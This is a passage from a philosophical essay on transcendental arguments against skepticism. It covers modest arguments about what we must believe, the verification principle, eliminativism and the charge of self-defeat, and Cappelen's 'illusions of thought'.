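2. We can do this only if we think of the world as containing facts that make those beliefs true or false.
3. We can think of facts in this way only if we take them to hold whether or not anyone believes that they do.
4. We can take them to hold independently only if we can conceive that all our beliefs about them are false.

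Schüz thinks this leads to a contradiction. One of our beliefs about the world is that it contains facts that hold whatever we believe. By line 4, we must be able to conceive that this belief is false along with all the others. But if it were false, and we still had beliefs about a world, the facts would depend on our beliefs, and so, according to Schüz, some of our beliefs would have to be true.

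Schüz responds that the belief in independent facts can't turn out false because it is part of our standard for calling anything objective, much as the standard meter in Paris was part of our system for measuring length. Stroud's objection would then apply only to ordinary beliefs about the world, and transcendental arguments could still establish truths that are part of the standard.

The weak point is the step from dependence to truth, since facts can depend on what people believe and still contradict it. If everybody believes that a restaurant will be too crowded tonight, they will stay away and it will be empty. A world in which all facts behaved like this would be very strange, but not obviously inconceivable. Schüz doesn't offer the result as an answer to skepticism about the external world. A person could agree that there are independent facts and still deny that anyone has a method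 for finding out what they are.

### Arguments about what we must believe

Most philosophers who accepted Stroud's objection settled for *modest* transcendental arguments, which conclude only that we must believe something, or that things must appear to us in a certain way. Stroud thought even this had some value, because if nobody could think without a certain belief, nobody could consistently find it false. He compared finding it false to saying, "I believe that it is raining, and it is not raining." This could be true of me, but I couldn't sensibly assert it. He called such beliefs *invulnerable*, though he admitted that they might still be false and that this might not seem very reassuring. Strawson later took a similar view. He stopped trying to prove the skeptic wrong and used transcendental arguments to show which of our beliefs are so basic that no doubt could shift them.

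Suppose a modest argument showed that everyone who thinks must believe there is a criterion of truth. Sextus Empiricus would then have been wrong about himself, because he would have held this belief while sincerely reporting that he had suspended judgment. This would support what Jonathan Barnes said about the man in the tepid bath. But the argument wouldn't show that there is a criterion. It's also doubtful that everyone who thinks has such a belief. Sally, for example, thinks her marble is in the basket, but she may never have had an opinion about how to tell true beliefs from false ones.

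Stern defends using modest arguments against a different skeptic, who says that our beliefs fail by our own standards. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one of his examples is our belief that other people have minds. We seem to infer this from our own case alone, which is very little evidence. A modest argument might be that other people must appear to us as persons with minds, because otherwise we couldn't learn to apply words like "pain" to ourselves. If so, the belief rests on how other people appear to us and not on a bad inference. This is a good answer to someone who accepts experience as a reason for belief, even though experience can mislead us. It wouldn't satisfy a skeptic who asks whether the appearance is correct.

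### How anyone could know what thought requires

Stern has his own reason for giving up the more ambitious arguments. The skeptic doubts our eyes because they sometimes mislead us. A transcendental argument relies on our judgment about what is possible, which is sometimes wrong too, so the skeptic can doubt that judgment on the same grounds. If we reply that the mere possibility of error is no reason for doubt, we could have said the same about our eyes, and we wouldn't have needed the transcendental argument.

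Thomas Grundmann and Catrin Misselhorn objected that the skeptic himself relies on such judgments when he says that we could be brains in vats. Stern answers that a skeptic has no settled position to defend and will use these judgments when they produce doubt and drop them when they don't. This describes Sextus well, since he borrowed his opponents' theories in this way, but it is a less convincing defense of someone who claims to have *shown* that we know nothing.

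Mizrahi, in *Transcendental Arguments, Conceivability, and Global vs. Local Skepticism*, thinks that claims about what thought requires must rest on our inability to conceive of thought without it. He gives three reasons not to rely on this:

- A person may fail to conceive of something that others can conceive. Physicists before the nineteenth century would have found it hard to imagine that we live in a four-dimensional space-time.
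- Some things may be possible even though no human being could conceive of them, just as there are things that ants can't conceive of.
- Physicists accept that one particle can pass through two slits at the same time. Many people find this inconceivable, and if that showed it to be impossible, they would have to reject quantum mechanics.

Stephan Körner had raised a related difficulty. To show that thought requires one particular set of concepts, we would have to rule out every alternative, including those we can't imagine.

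Mizrahi's warning applies well to the premise that content needs a test. Schlick and Dummett both defended this premise partly by asking how else we could learn what a sentence means. That question supports the premise only as long as nobody can think of another way, and people have suggested that we learn the words separately and then combine them. The warning applies less to the premise that content needs truth-conditions. Aristotle's point that someone who rules nothing out says nothing seems to follow from what it is to say something, and depends less on a failure to imagine alternatives.

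### The argument in the skeptic's hands

A skeptic can also accept the verification principle and use it himself. Greenberg sets out his argument in three lines:

1. Nobody can ever confirm or disconfirm that objects exist unperceived.
2. If nobody can ever confirm or disconfirm a statement, it is meaningless.
3. So "Objects exist unperceived" is meaningless.

Stroud thought that this would make skepticism stronger, because we would neither know whether the statement was true nor understand it. Ehring explains that the skeptic doesn't have to understand the statement to say that nobody can test it. Someone who says that nobody could know whether "Angels exist" is true is talking about the words, so he doesn't have to grant that they mean anything.

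Peter Hacker replied that the usual skeptic, who follows Descartes, claims to know his own experiences while doubting that there are objects. If we can use concepts of experiences only because we can also use concepts of objects, he can't keep concepts of experiences and give up concepts of objects. Richard Rorty called this a *parasitism* argument. Ehring objects that the argument still needs the verification principle to refute the skeptic. This seems right if the aim is to prove that there are objects, since we could need the concept of an object even if there were none. But the argument does answer a skeptic who says that talk about objects is *meaningless* but talk about his own experiences isn't.

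A bolder skeptic might apply the verification principle to every statement at once, including statements about his own experiences. If he were right that nobody can test any of them, he would have to conclude that no thought has content. The original argument from meaning ends with this conclusion, which its defenders assume nobody could accept.

### Whether denying content defeats itself

Some philosophers have defended views close to this one for other reasons. *Eliminativists* think science may show that there are no beliefs, much as chemists found there was no phlogiston, the substance that was supposed to escape from burning things. Lynne Rudder Baker argued in *Saving Belief* (1987) that denying the existence of beliefs would be a kind of cognitive suicide. If nobody believes anything, nobody can believe eliminativism or have good reasons for believing it. It's also hard to see how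 anybody could assert it, since a person who asserts something usually intends to express a belief.

In "The Status of Content" (1990), Paul Boghossian considered two ways of denying that there are facts about content, according to the review of *Content and Justification* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews.

Sentences that attribute truth-conditions can't all be false. Suppose the sentence "'Snow is white' has the truth-condition that snow is white" is false. A sentence can be false only if it has a truth-condition that isn't met, so this sentence has one. Another sentence that correctly attributed that truth-condition to it would then be true.

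Someone might say instead that sentences about content don't state facts, and so are neither true nor false. Kripke's solution to the puzzle about plus was of this type, since he asked only when people are entitled to say that Jones means plus. Boghossian asked what "true" means in this proposal. If the deflationists are right about truth, any meaningful declarative sentence, including one about content, has a truth-condition, because we can put it into their schema. If truth is a more substantial property, it should be a matter of fact whether a sentence has a truth-condition. But on this proposal, sentences about truth-conditions don't state facts.

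Michael Devitt isn't an eliminativist, but he thinks that none of these arguments works. In *Transcendentalism About Content* (1990), he argues that they all beg the question in the same way. Their proponents describe the eliminativist's position in terms she rejects, then object that she can't use those terms consistently. She doesn't have to say that her view is true, that she believes it, or that sentences about content are false. She can say that there are no truth-conditions, and leave it to a later science to explain what she is doing when she makes these sounds. Paul Churchland made the point with a parody. People once thought that living things contained a vital spirit, and they could have argued that anyone who denied this must be dead and therefore not worth listening to.

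The charge of self-defeat is that if somebody thinks that no thought has content, that thought has content and so is false. This is hard to dispute, but it shows only that nobody could be right in thinking that no thought has content. To show that some thought does have content, we would have to add that somebody is thinking something, which the eliminativist denies. Lucretius faced a similar problem in arguing against the man who says that nothing is known.

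The parody is less effective against Boghossian than against Baker. We can explain what it is to be alive without mentioning vital spirit, so the person who denied vital spirit could say why he wasn't dead. An eliminativist about content has no comparable explanation yet of how she differs from someone merely making noises. She can answer that she doesn't need one now to be right. *Trascendentalismo, contenido semántico y verdad* defends her differently, by arguing that applying the notion of truth to sentences is consistent with denying that there are any contents.

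According to a summary on PhilPeople, T. Parent suggests that we treat talk about the mind as a kind of fiction. "Sally thinks that the marble is in the basket" would then be true in roughly the way "Sherlock Holmes lived in Baker Street" is true. But a story describes events, and it isn't clear how it could do this if nothing had content.

In *Transcending Transcendentalism*, Devitt and Rey (1991) call transcendental arguments "a risky business" because people use them to draw substantial conclusions about the world without investigating it. Devitt and Rey think people have learned this lesson in geometry and physics, but not yet in psychology. Kant, for example, thought we could know without experiment that the space around us obeys Euclid's geometry, but it turned out not to.

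All this protects eliminativists but does little for an ordinary skeptic, who can't give up the premise that he has thoughts without giving up his doubts.

### Seeming to think and failing

A person could accept that people have thoughts and still wonder whether she is having one now. Cappelen (2013), in *Nonsense and Illusions of Thought*, argues that people can have an *illusion of thought*, in which they seem to themselves to be thinking something when they are not. This can happen even when no one is careless, because whether a word has content may depend on how someone introduced it and how it passed between speakers.

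The word "turkey," for example, first applied to the guinea fowl, which reached western Europe through Turkey, and later to the American bird. Gareth Evans thought that the word had no content for a period in between, when people had mixed up information from the two birds. The students who learned to call a novelist "post-utopian" may be in a similar position. If their professor never gave the word a meaning, and they use it to mean whatever he means by it, then they have learned a sentence without a thought to go with it. Cappelen suspects that this happens often, even among philosophers who use the word "intuitive," though he admits that showing it in any particular case takes detailed historical work.

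Cappelen discusses three arguments that illusions of thought are impossible:

- To be under an illusion, a student must have a false belief, presumably that she is thinking that Elaine is a post-utopian. But if "Elaine is a post-utopian" is nonsense, then so is the sentence that describes this belief, and nonsense can't be false. Cappelen answers that her false belief may be only "*That* was a thought," about whatever just went through her mind.
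- Åsa Wikforss objected that people reason with these supposed thoughts and act on them. Cappelen answers that we can explain what they do by their false beliefs. The student writes the sentence in her exam because she believes that it expresses a thought and that the professor will reward it.
- The idea of nonsense might seem to depend on the verification principle. Cappelen answers that every serious theory of meaning leaves room for it. If meaning depends on use, for example, people can be wrong about whether they use a word in a way that gives it meaning.

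His answers are plausible, but the first two require the student to have other thoughts that do have content. She has real beliefs about what went through her mind and about the professor, and a real wish to pass. Cappelen himself says that genuine thoughts always accompany an illusion of thought. When someone reads "It is intuitive that there are mountains in Switzerland," she may fail to think what the sentence seems to say, but she probably does think that there are mountains in Switzerland.

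If the failure were total, so that none of a person's states had content, she couldn't falsely believe that she was thinking, because a false belief has content. Cappelen suggests that an illusion might not need a false belief, just as Macbeth could have an illusion of a dagger without believing that there was one. But it still looked to Macbeth as if there was a dagger in front of him, and that appearance has content too. Someone whose states had no content wouldn't be under any illusion. On Millikan's theory, the states of a person's accidental double would have no content, so if the double said the words "Do I have any thoughts?", it wouldn't be wondering anything.

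Nobody can be *deceived* into believing that she thinks, because being deceived requires thinking. This is a good reason to accept the first premise of the reversed argument, although an eliminativist will object that calling someone "deceived" already assumes that there are contents. But the premise is only that we have some thoughts with content, not that any particular sentence expresses one. A student may seem to be thinking about whether Elaine is a post-utopian, but the student can't conclude from that alone that there is a way to tell.
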